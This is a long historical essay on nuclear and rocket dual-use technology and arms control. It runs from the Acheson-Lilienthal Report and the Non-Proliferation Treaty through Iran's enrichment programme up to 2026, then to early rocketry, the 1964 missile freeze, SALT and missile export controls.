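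The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 sorted nuclear activities into dangerous and safe ones. The dangerous ones were mining uranium, producing fissile material and making weapons. The safe ones were using radioactive isotopes in medicine and research, running small research reactors, and running power reactors on "denatured" fuel, meaning fissile material altered to make it hard to use in a bomb. The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run everything dangerous, and that countries and companies be allowed to do the rest under licence.

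Under an ordinary ban, an inspector at an enrichment plant must work out what the owners intend to do with the uranium. Under the board's plan, only the Authority could own such plants, so a national one would be a violation whatever its purpose, and an inspector would only have to find it. The Authority would also do the most advanced research in the field, so it could recruit good scientists and would know what to look for. The board wanted the Authority's plants spread among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would give other countries clear warning, and they would still have plants on theirs.

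Denaturing was the weakest part of the plan. Within weeks, scientists from the Manhattan Project explained publicly that it would delay a determined government but not stop it. The plan also had a political drawback for the United States, which would have to hand over its knowledge and eventually its plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges that this would hasten the end of the American monopoly, though the board thought the monopoly would end anyway.

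### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the proposal to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch accepted most of the plan but insisted that any country that broke the rules face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Enforcement had been left out of the original plan to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. A Los Alamos National Laboratory article describes that version as relying on transparency and cooperation, which meant that it depended on Soviet goodwill.

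The two governments also disagreed about whether disarmament or controls should come first. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, the United States would eliminate its bombs only once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one. In June 1946, five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed banning and destroying all nuclear weapons first and discussing how to check compliance afterwards. The Soviet Union would have to open its mines and laboratories under the American plan while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's proposal required the United States to give up its bombs without knowing what the Soviet Union was doing. In July, while the talks were under way, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific.

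At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a news report by Kihss (1946). The Soviet abstention fell far short of consent, and the plan failed within weeks.

Baruch's attack on the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse the plan, but dropping that demand would probably not have saved it. A Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Soviet Union was already working hard on a bomb, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, and tested one in August 1949. American officials never considered changing the order of the plan's steps. They thought Soviet troops threatened Europe and that the bomb was holding them back. The air disarmament talks at Geneva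 had failed over the same kind of problem.

### Atoms for Peace and the fears of American officials

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a far less ambitious scheme, Atoms for Peace. Governments would give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would pass it on for medicine, farming and electricity. Very little uranium reached the agency's store. More important, the United States began supplying research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries in return for a promise of peaceful use. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada became suppliers too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 to both promote and inspect nuclear energy.

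Internal documents that Vaynman and Volpe collected show that American officials understood the danger from the start. In 1955 Gerard Smith, who advised the secretary of state on atomic energy, wrote that many countries would soon produce large quantities of material "equally useful for peaceful or military purposes". A 1963 intelligence estimate described the plutonium route as a "well-marked trail" whose early stages were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". In 1968 State Department planners concluded that the countries with the most developed civilian programmes would be nearest to a bomb.

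These judgements about what countries would be able to do were much more accurate than forecasts of what they would do. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries, but today there are nine.

Smith expected inspectors to need complete access to plants and full knowledge of how they operated. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered a new enrichment technology, the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the two kinds of uranium. His commission suggested stationing inspectors permanently at the edge of a centrifuge site, where they could measure the electricity and uranium going in and the product and waste coming out.

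Vaynman and Volpe think that governments could accept intrusive nuclear inspections mainly because nuclear technology has few other uses. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not complain that the inspectors would learn about the country's armed forces. Inspections also benefited West Germany by letting it show Moscow that it was not secretly building a bomb, which gave the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

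### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards (inspection and accounting) on all their nuclear material. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

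The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not include a list of forbidden technologies. The chief American negotiator, William Foster, told the Senate that a comprehensive definition of manufacturing a weapon was "not possible". A member may therefore enrich uranium or separate plutonium as long as inspectors can check where the material goes. Lilienthal's board had wanted to take such plants out of national control, and had written that inspection alone could not make them safe. The drafters accepted the risk because governments that were building a nuclear industry would not have signed a treaty that banned these plants.

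Philip Farley, an American official, argued for inspection in 1967. He wrote that intelligence agencies could often find a nuclear plant on their own but usually could not tell what went on inside. President Johnson offered to open America's civilian plants to inspection as well, to answer the complaint that inspections would burden only the countries without bombs.

There are two main objections to the bargain. India, which never joined, regarded it as a permanent privilege for five countries, and the five have kept their weapons. The other objection is that a member can build up nearly everything it needs for a bomb in the open and then leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But no other member has left, and Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea and several others that once looked into building a bomb gave up the idea.

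### India's explosion and the response of the suppliers

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, later named Cirus, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier required inspections. Indian engineers built their own reprocessing plant and extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

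When India called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful explosion, it was drawing on an accepted idea, though the description sounds absurd now. The United States had tested nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing natural gas, the Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred such explosions, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty has an article on sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. A device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, so only the Indian government's stated purpose distinguished its device from a bomb. Raja Ramanna, who led the scientific team, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb.

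The main exporting countries began meeting in London the next year and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. American diplomats wanted to restrict enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water as the most sensitive parts of the industry. Vaynman and Volpe report that other suppliers refused to accept such broad formal limits, and the group asked only for "restraint" in its guidelines. The group did agree to require international safeguards from all buyers of nuclear equipment, including countries outside the treaty.

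These controls slowed some programmes. Under American pressure, France dropped plans to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. But Pakistan obtained enrichment technology through Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco and took centrifuge designs home. His colleagues bought many of the parts from European firms, often choosing items that were not yet on any control list. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

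In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, even though India still had nuclear weapons and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States wanted India as a partner and a customer. The exemption weakened the argument that a country would face lasting consequences for building nuclear weapons outside the treaty, as India had.

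### How close reactor fuel is to weapons material

Safeguards work rather like bookkeeping. Inspectors start with the amount of material in a plant at the last stocktaking, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find. Specialists call the difference "material unaccounted for":

MUF = beginning stock + receipts − shipments − ending stock

Accounting for nuclear material is simple at a reactor, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count, seal and film. It is harder in a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, because every measurement has some error. A large reprocessing plant might separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If its measurements were uncertain by 1 percent, 80 kilograms could be missing without showing up clearly in the annual accounts.

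The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, so the 80 kilograms in the example would be ten significant quantities. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For uranium below 20 percent it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because this uranium would take much longer to turn into weapons material. Inspectors deal with such gaps by measuring more often and using cameras and seals as well as accounts.

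Most of the work of enriching uranium to the 90 percent that weapons designers prefer is done by the time it reaches 4.5 percent, even though 4.5 is only a twentieth of 90. This is because enrichment consists of removing uranium-238, and most of that is removed at the start. If x is the share of uranium-235, there are (1 − x)/x atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. The table gives the number of uranium-238 atoms for every nine atoms of uranium-235.

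| Level of enrichment | Uranium-238 atoms for every nine of uranium-235 | Share of the effort to reach 90% already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural uranium) | about 1,257 | none |
| 4.5% (typical power reactor fuel) | 191 | about 70% |
| 20% (fuel for some research reactors) | 36 | about 90% |
| 60% | 6 | about 98% |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 1 | all |

The last column uses separative work, the industry's standard measure of enrichment effort. The shares vary by a few percentage points depending on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste.

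The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched up to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This is consistent with agency head Rafael Grossi's warning, reported in the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), that Iran could build as many as ten bombs if it chose to. Iran also had about 6,024 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 5 percent. This could contain as much as 301 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the 60 percent material, but that is only about four significant quantities at 75 kilograms each.

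For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes that a state would need weeks to turn highly enriched uranium into finished weapon components, and three to twelve months to do the same with reactor-grade uranium. Inspectors should therefore verify highly enriched uranium every month, but a yearly check is enough for reactor fuel. A state with finished components would still need a working design, and usually a missile or aircraft to carry the bomb. Specialists use the term "nuclear latency" for the position of a country that has enrichment plants and a stockpile but no bomb.

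These calculations work only for material that inspectors know about. Before 1991 inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and reported no diversion of the material that Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, some of it in other buildings on the same site. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including some where a government has declared no nuclear material.

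Centrifuges have made enrichment plants easier to hide. Oak Ridge's diffusion building was half a mile long and used enormous amounts of electricity. Iran built a centrifuge plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Western intelligence agencies found it before Iran declared it in 2009, but they could easily have missed a smaller one.

### Whether civilian programmes lead to weapons

Political scientists have tried to measure whether civilian nuclear work makes a bomb more likely. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start and to finish a weapons programme, especially if they faced military threats. He argues that civilian help trains people and lowers the cost of a bomb, so leaders are more tempted to build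 one in a crisis.

Critics replied in *International Security* the following year. Christoph Bluth doubted that the link was causal. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a research reactor, which would produce the same correlation even if reactors had no influence on the decision to build a bomb. Matthew Kroenig argued that Fuhrmann had grouped together different kinds of help. In his own study, *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Kroenig separated out "sensitive assistance", meaning weapon designs, fissile material, or enrichment and reprocessing plants. Countries that received it were more likely to get the bomb, but ordinary civilian help had no such effect.

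Later work supports parts of both views. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving IAEA technical aid related to making or processing nuclear fuel were more likely to pursue weapons. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek a bomb. He thinks that such programmes make a bomb easier to build, but also make secret work more likely to attract attention and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

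The results conflict less than they seem to, because an agreement to train physicists, a reprocessing plant and a power station carry different risks. Even large relative effects are small in absolute terms. Fewer than 20 countries have ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons, in more than 10,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). The average risk was therefore less than 0.2 percent per country per year, and a factor that multiplied it by five would still leave it below 1 percent.

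Such small numbers also make the statistics fragile. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan warned in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009) that researchers disagree about when particular programmes began and ended, and changing a few dates can alter a result. In 2016, Mark Bell tested many of the standard explanations for proliferation and found that most predicted it poorly.

Simple counts are easier to check, though they cannot show cause. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and seven of them have nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea have weapons but no nuclear power stations. *Almost Nuclear* (2015), by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, lists enrichment and reprocessing facilities built since 1939 in more than 30 countries, some only on a laboratory scale. All ten countries that have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled them, had at least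 one such facility. So a country needs this kind of facility to make its own bomb, but about two-thirds of the countries that have had one never built a weapon. Japan, for example, has separated tonnes of plutonium but has no nuclear weapons.

Researchers also disagree about whether latency protects a country. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that latent countries were less often the target of military disputes, while Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), found few such benefits. Iran's large enrichment programme brought sanctions, then a favourable deal, and later two rounds of air strikes.

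### Iran's enrichment programme up to 2026

Iran joined the treaty in 1970 and has always said that its programme is peaceful. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA and Western governments concluded that Iran had run an organised weapons programme until 2003.

Under a 2015 agreement with six major powers, Iran agreed for 15 years to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. It also accepted some of the most intrusive inspections ever negotiated. American officials calculated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and that April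 began enriching to 60 percent, a level for which commercial power stations have no use.

By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would probably need less than a week to enrich enough uranium for a first bomb. American intelligence agencies also judged that Iran was not building one. Both assessments could be true, because a country can be able to enrich uranium quickly without having decided to build a bomb. But other governments would have very little time to react if they had misjudged that decision.

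On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to see it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of the planned visit, and the United States joined in on 22 June, hitting three nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that outsiders knew to be operating. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

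Grossi told the board in November that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that had not been bombed (IAEA, 2025). An agreement signed in Cairo in September was supposed to extend inspections to the rest, but Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the board passed a resolution demanding more information. The agency's June 2026 report describes satellite images showing regular traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels in February 2026, and Iran refused.

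The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, while talks were under way, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Inspections stopped again, then resumed on 1 June at the Bushehr nuclear power station, which runs on Russian fuel and had never been the main worry. The agency told its board that it could give no information about the current size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium. Since February 2021 it had not seen the workshops that make Iran's centrifuges, so it had lost track of the centrifuges too.

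Later that month it looked as if this might change. *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites* (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026) reports that the American and Iranian presidents had signed an interim memorandum under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium. Grossi said that inspections of the enrichment sites would go ahead. The day before, Iran's foreign ministry had denied that inspectors were due to visit the sites bombed in 2025.

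By mid-November Iran had still not let inspectors in. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Bushehr was the only place they had visited in the previous quarter. The IAEA was also growing more worried about the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency admitting that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

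The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pointed out that the IAEA saw no technical obstacle to a visit. Iran replied that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, complained that holding Iran responsible for the disruption of monitoring meant blaming the victim, according to the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran has a real security concern, because a list of what survived and where would help anyone planning another attack. This gives Iran the most reason to hide the uranium that inspectors most need to check, but the treaty does not let a member suspend safeguards over such a concern.

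Bombing reduced Iran's capacity for large-scale enrichment, but its effect on the time Iran would need for a first bomb is much less certain, because about 98 percent of the enrichment effort has already gone into the 60 percent material. If that stock survived, a few centrifuges in an undeclared building could finish the enrichment. The agency had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms before the strikes, but it now cannot tell whether the material is buried, intact or somewhere else.

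Iran could settle the matter by shipping the uranium abroad, as it did with most of its low-enriched stock under the 2015 agreement. In November 2026 the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council ruled this out again, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The remaining option is to dilute the uranium inside Iran, but inspectors would first have to find out how much there is.

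## Rockets for space launch and for missiles, 1926 to 2026

A government with enough fissile material for a bomb still needs a way to deliver the bomb. From the late 1950s the most feared way was a long-range rocket, which could fly between the Soviet Union and the United States in about half an hour and could not be reliably stopped by any defence. The same rocket could put a satellite into orbit. In the early decades of rocketry, outsiders found it as hard to judge what a particular rocket was for as to judge what a particular combustion engine was for, even though rockets have far fewer uses.

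### From the rocket societies to the V-2

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who hoped people would one day live in space, published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903:

Δv = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust gas, m₀ is its mass with full tanks, and m₁ is its mass once the fuel is gone. The payload is part of both masses, so the same rocket goes faster, and therefore farther, with a lighter payload.

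On 16 March 1926 the American physicist Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket from a farm in Massachusetts. It burned petrol and liquid oxygen, flew for two and a half seconds and came down 56 metres away. The next year German enthusiasts who wanted to reach other planets founded a Society for Space Travel. Its members, who were always short of money, later tested small rockets at a disused ammunition dump in Berlin.

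The German army had money, and the Treaty of Versailles restricted its heavy guns but did not mention rockets. In late 1932 the army hired one of the society's members, the 20-year-old Wernher von Braun. His team's large rocket, later called the V-2, first flew successfully in October 1942. It weighed nearly 13 tonnes and carried a one-tonne warhead about 320 kilometres. Germany fired some 3,000 of them from September 1944, mostly at London and Antwerp, and killed about 2,700 people in Britain. Many more people died as forced labourers building the rockets. The V-2 was expensive and only accurate enough to hit somewhere in a large city, so long-range rockets made little military sense until a single warhead could destroy a city.

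After the war the victors divided up the rockets and the engineers. The United States took von Braun and more than 60 working V-2s, and used many of them for research, with scientific instruments in place of the warhead. One took the first photographs of the Earth from space in October 1946. The Soviet Union took most of the factories. *Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)*, a declassified American intelligence history, describes how Soviet engineers turned a V-2 repair works into an assembly plant and reopened the engine test stands. In October 1946 the Soviet authorities moved German specialists to the USSR, mostly against their will. The Germans were told to expect a stay of up to five years, but some stayed at least eight. The Soviet authorities then dismantled the plants they had just repaired and shipped them to the USSR as well.

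### The missile that launched Sputnik

Sergei Korolev, who had started in a Moscow rocket club, designed the R-7 to carry a heavy nuclear warhead to the United States. In August 1957 it flew about 6,000 kilometres across the Soviet Union, but its dummy warhead broke up on re-entering the atmosphere. Six weeks later a modified R-7 put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Sputnik did not have to survive re-entry, so the Soviet Union could launch a satellite before it had a usable intercontinental missile.

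American politicians treated the launch as a military event. Richelson (2015), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Space Program*, quotes Senator Stuart Symington calling it "proof of growing Communist superiority in the all important missile field". The rocket, the R-7, was powerful enough to reach the United States, but it was a poor weapon. Crews needed many hours to prepare it and could not keep it fuelled for long because the liquid oxygen boiled away. It also stood on enormous open pads, and the Soviet Union built only a handful of them. The R-7 was much better as a space launcher, and its descendant, the Soyuz rocket, was still carrying crews into orbit in the 2020s.

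The United States also built its first launchers from missiles. It launched its first satellite in January 1958 on a version of the Redstone, a short-range missile, and later used modified Atlas intercontinental missiles to put the first American astronauts into orbit. Vaynman and Volpe note that the last launcher derived from the Thor missile was not retired until 2018.

### How a satellite launcher differs from a missile

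A missile does not have to reach orbit, but to cross an ocean it needs almost the same speed. A satellite in a circular orbit travels at √(GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Earth and r the distance from the Earth's centre. A missile on the most economical path needs a speed of

v = √[ (GM/R) × 2 sin(φ/2) / (1 + sin(φ/2)) ]

where R is the Earth's radius and φ is the angle between launch site and target, measured at the Earth's centre. A flight of 10,000 kilometres goes a quarter of the way round the world, so φ is about 90 degrees. The speeds below leave out air resistance and the Earth's rotation.

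| Task | Speed needed at the end of powered flight |
|---|---|
| Hit a target 300 km away | 1.7 km/s |
| Hit a target 1,000 km away | 3.0 km/s |
| Hit a target 5,500 km away | 6.1 km/s |
| Hit a target 10,000 km away | 7.2 km/s |
| Stay in orbit 200 km up | 7.8 km/s |

A rocket that can orbit a satellite can send a somewhat heavier payload to another continent, and engineers can often turn a long-range missile into a launcher by adding a small stage on top. Both kinds of rocket need powerful engines, a light body, guidance, stages that separate cleanly and radio equipment to report on the flight.

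The largest technical difference comes at the end of the flight. A warhead re-enters the atmosphere at around 7 kilometres a second and has to survive the heat, while most satellites don't need to return intact. Crew capsules also need heat shields, but they slow down high in the atmosphere and land by parachute, whereas a warhead has to keep much of its speed and land close to its target.

Missiles also need more exact guidance than rockets that launch satellites. On a 10,000-kilometre flight, an error of one metre per second in a missile's final speed moves the point of impact by about six kilometres. The same error leaves a satellite three or four kilometres too high or too low on the far side of its orbit, which its operators can usually correct or ignore.

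Launch crews can spend days preparing a satellite launcher and then wait for good weather. A missile crew may have only minutes, so missile designers prefer solid fuel or liquids that can sit in the tanks for years, like those in the large Soviet missiles of the 1970s. Fuel is an imperfect clue to a rocket's purpose, though, because several civilian launchers also use solid fuel. Basing is a better clue. A missile has to survive an attack before it can retaliate, so militaries pay for protection that no space agency would buy for a satellite launcher. According to figures that Vaynman and Volpe cite, the hardened underground silo for an American Titan II cost about $78 million in 2022 prices, compared with $20.7 million for the missile inside it.

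### The missile freeze that failed

In the early 1960s this clue was not yet much use, because both superpowers still launched many of their missiles from above ground. In September 1961 the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) called Tyuratam, the main Soviet test site, an "ICBM and space launching rangehead" (an ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile). The first American intelligence estimate devoted entirely to the Soviet space programme, produced in December 1962, reported that the space and missile programmes "used the same boosters and launching facilities". It also quoted a Soviet scientist who said his country made no distinction between military and civilian space projects.

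Analysts knew where the Soviet rockets were but not what each one would carry, even though they had satellite photographs, intercepted signals and radars in Turkey and Iran. Richelson describes how in 1963 they also studied two Soviet documentaries about the first cosmonauts to work out the layout of the launch pads.

President Johnson proposed a "verified freeze" on strategic missiles and bombers in January 1964, in a message to the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. The National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control* calls it a partial freeze on the number and characteristics of offensive and defensive systems. The United States and the Soviet Union could still have explored space, so verification would have had to include checking that their space rockets were not additional missiles.

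The American plan dealt with this by inspecting the space programme as well. As Vaynman and Volpe reconstruct it, each country would have had to

- declare every factory that made missiles or space boosters,
- give notice of how many boosters it planned to build and what each was for,
- announce every launch and let foreign inspectors look at the rocket beforehand.

Neither country would have faced a limit on the number of space boosters. Inspectors would have checked that neither stockpiled them for conversion into missiles. Stockpiling was a real danger when forces were small. The Soviet Union had roughly 200 intercontinental missiles in 1964, so 50 hidden boosters would have added a quarter to its force.

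ACDA (2025), a formerly confidential history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, shows that American officials disagreed about how far to rely on intelligence alone. The agency was more willing to do so than the CIA or the Defense Department. The officials never told the Soviet side how many inspections they wanted, both because they disagreed and because they wanted to keep room for bargaining. Some were privately uneasy about being inspected. Vaynman and Volpe found a July 1964 memorandum warning that inspections of re-entry vehicles might reveal secrets about American warheads.

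When the American delegate presented the inspection plan in August 1964, the Soviet delegation called it excessive. Its ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, hinted in private that something might be possible if the United States dropped inspections, but he made no counter-offer. Soviet diplomats also complained that the freeze left out short-range missiles and would allow a planned NATO nuclear fleet. Hansard (1964) records a British minister telling Parliament on 28 July, before the Americans had fully explained their inspection plan, that the Russians "still will not accept the proposal".

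That timing makes it hard to blame inspections alone. The United States had about four times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have kept it that way. ACDA concludes that the Soviet government would not accept measures that preserved American superiority. Vaynman and Volpe also mention this motive but put more weight on the difficulty of telling the two kinds of rocket apart.

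### What had changed by 1971

Soviet engineers began to develop space rockets separately from missiles because they wanted to go to the Moon. *CIA's National Intelligence Estimate of March 1967* reports that all major Soviet space missions up to mid-1965 had used military boosters with extra stages on top. These boosters were too small for the missions that followed. Analysts judged that a new rocket, now called the Proton, was the first Soviet booster meant only for space, although they thought its designers might once have intended it to carry a 100-megaton bomb. They had also seen the Soviet Union build a launch complex on the scale of the American Apollo site.

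A later annotator of the estimate points out that the analysts credited the Proton with a payload of 27,000 pounds, when the true figure at the time was about 18,400. They overestimated the rocket's power but correctly identified its purpose, which mattered more for arms control.

Soviet missiles and space launchers diverged gradually. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Space Program* (1969), the Soviet Union was still using one of its largest missiles, the SS-9, to launch satellites. By July 1971, when the intelligence agencies produced their next full estimate, they could readily distinguish missiles from space launchers. They attributed this to more complicated Soviet space missions, which needed their own boosters and launch facilities.

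From the mid-1960s the United States moved its missiles into silos, and the Soviet Union did the same on a large scale. Mobile missiles later travelled on special heavy vehicles that most civilian space programmes had no use for.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore date a shift from low to high distinguishability to about 1970. The evidence supports this better for deployed missiles than for the rockets themselves. A missile in its silo had become easy to recognise, even if an almost identical rocket was launching a weather satellite elsewhere. The CIA's *Soviet Space Programs* (December 1973) reported that military crews still launched all Soviet satellites for practical uses, such as communications and weather, on military boosters from military bases. About three-quarters of Soviet launches served military purposes, and the big new boosters were for prestige missions.

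### Why the talks of the 1970s could do without inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969. In May 1972 they agreed to stop building new silos and other fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with 1,618. They limited launchers because satellites could photograph a silo but not a missile stored in a warehouse. Each side would use its own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's. The second SALT treaty, signed in 1979 but never formally in force, exempted launch pads for space exploration and barred both countries from converting them for missiles.

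Many historians give most of the credit for these agreements to better satellites. The Soviet Union could hardly have accepted a treaty without inspectors if neither side had been able to see the other's silos. But American satellites had been photographing Soviet launch sites since 1960, and ACDA describes American intelligence on missiles as already "excellent" in 1964. Satellites became more useful partly because the missiles had been moved into silos, where photographs could identify them. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the cameras and how much from the silos.

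Others point to détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Détente was well under way before the freeze failed. In 1963 the two governments set up a hot line and signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes without inspections, and the treaty left them out because Britain and the United States wanted seven inspections a year while the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. So by 1963 both governments were willing to sign agreements, but only ones that did not require them to admit inspectors.

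Parity probably explains the most about the timing of the freeze. The Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by the early 1970s, so a freeze no longer meant accepting inferiority. Parity also made cheating with space boosters less important, since 50 hidden rockets would now have added only about 3 percent to the Soviet force. But parity cannot explain why the two sides managed without inspections. To do so, they needed something to count that was both visible and unmistakably military.

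The history of multiple warheads supports this reading. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on missiles that could each carry several warheads to different targets, and asked for on-site inspection because nobody could count warheads from orbit. The Soviet Union refused, and the 1972 agreement did not limit multiple warheads. Both countries then deployed thousands of them. Talks on anti-satellite weapons also failed later in the decade.

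The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut long-range weapons. Both allowed inspections of military sites, but neither required access to civilian space factories. Vaynman and Volpe report that officials on both sides worried about spying under the 1987 treaty, because armies kept shorter-range missiles alongside their other weapons. Inspections under that treaty ended after a fixed period.

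### Controlling exports of rocket technology

The superpowers could recognise each other's finished missiles, but that was little help with a country that was only beginning to build rockets and might buy an engine before deciding how to use it. In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement among exporters that now has 35 members. Members apply its rules through their own export laws. The regime has no inspectors and no formal way to punish violations.

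The strictest rules cover any complete rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and its main parts, such as stages, engines and guidance sets. The founders chose 500 kilograms as the likely weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as a strategically important distance between neighbours in regions such as the Middle East. Members should refuse such exports by default, and they may not export the factories that make them at all. Members say they do not want to hold back civilian space programmes, but the rules treat satellite launchers and missiles alike, whatever their stated purpose.

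A rocket's range depends on its load, so the members look at what it could do with a lighter payload as well as at what the seller advertises. Suppose a firm offers a rocket built like the V-2 that carries one tonne for 280 kilometres, just inside the limit. With the one-tonne payload it weighs about 12.7 tonnes full and 4 tonnes empty. With half the payload it weighs 12.2 tonnes full and 3.5 tonnes empty. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives

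ln(12.2 / 3.5) ÷ ln(12.7 / 4.0) ≈ 1.08

so the lighter rocket ends up about 8 percent faster. At short distances range grows roughly with the square of speed, so it would fly about 17 percent further, or some 330 kilometres. The rocket therefore falls under the strictest rules even though the brochure says 280.

### India, North Korea and Iran

India is the clearest case of a space programme that contributed directly to a missile. In 1980 it launched a satellite on the SLV-3, a small solid-fuelled rocket. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, the engineer who led that project, then moved to the missile programme. In 1989 India tested its Agni missile, which used a first stage taken from the SLV-3. Vaynman and Volpe write that for many decades no country converted launchers into missiles. This is true of complete rockets, but they acknowledge in a note that India and Israel reused civilian solid-fuel motors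 in missiles.

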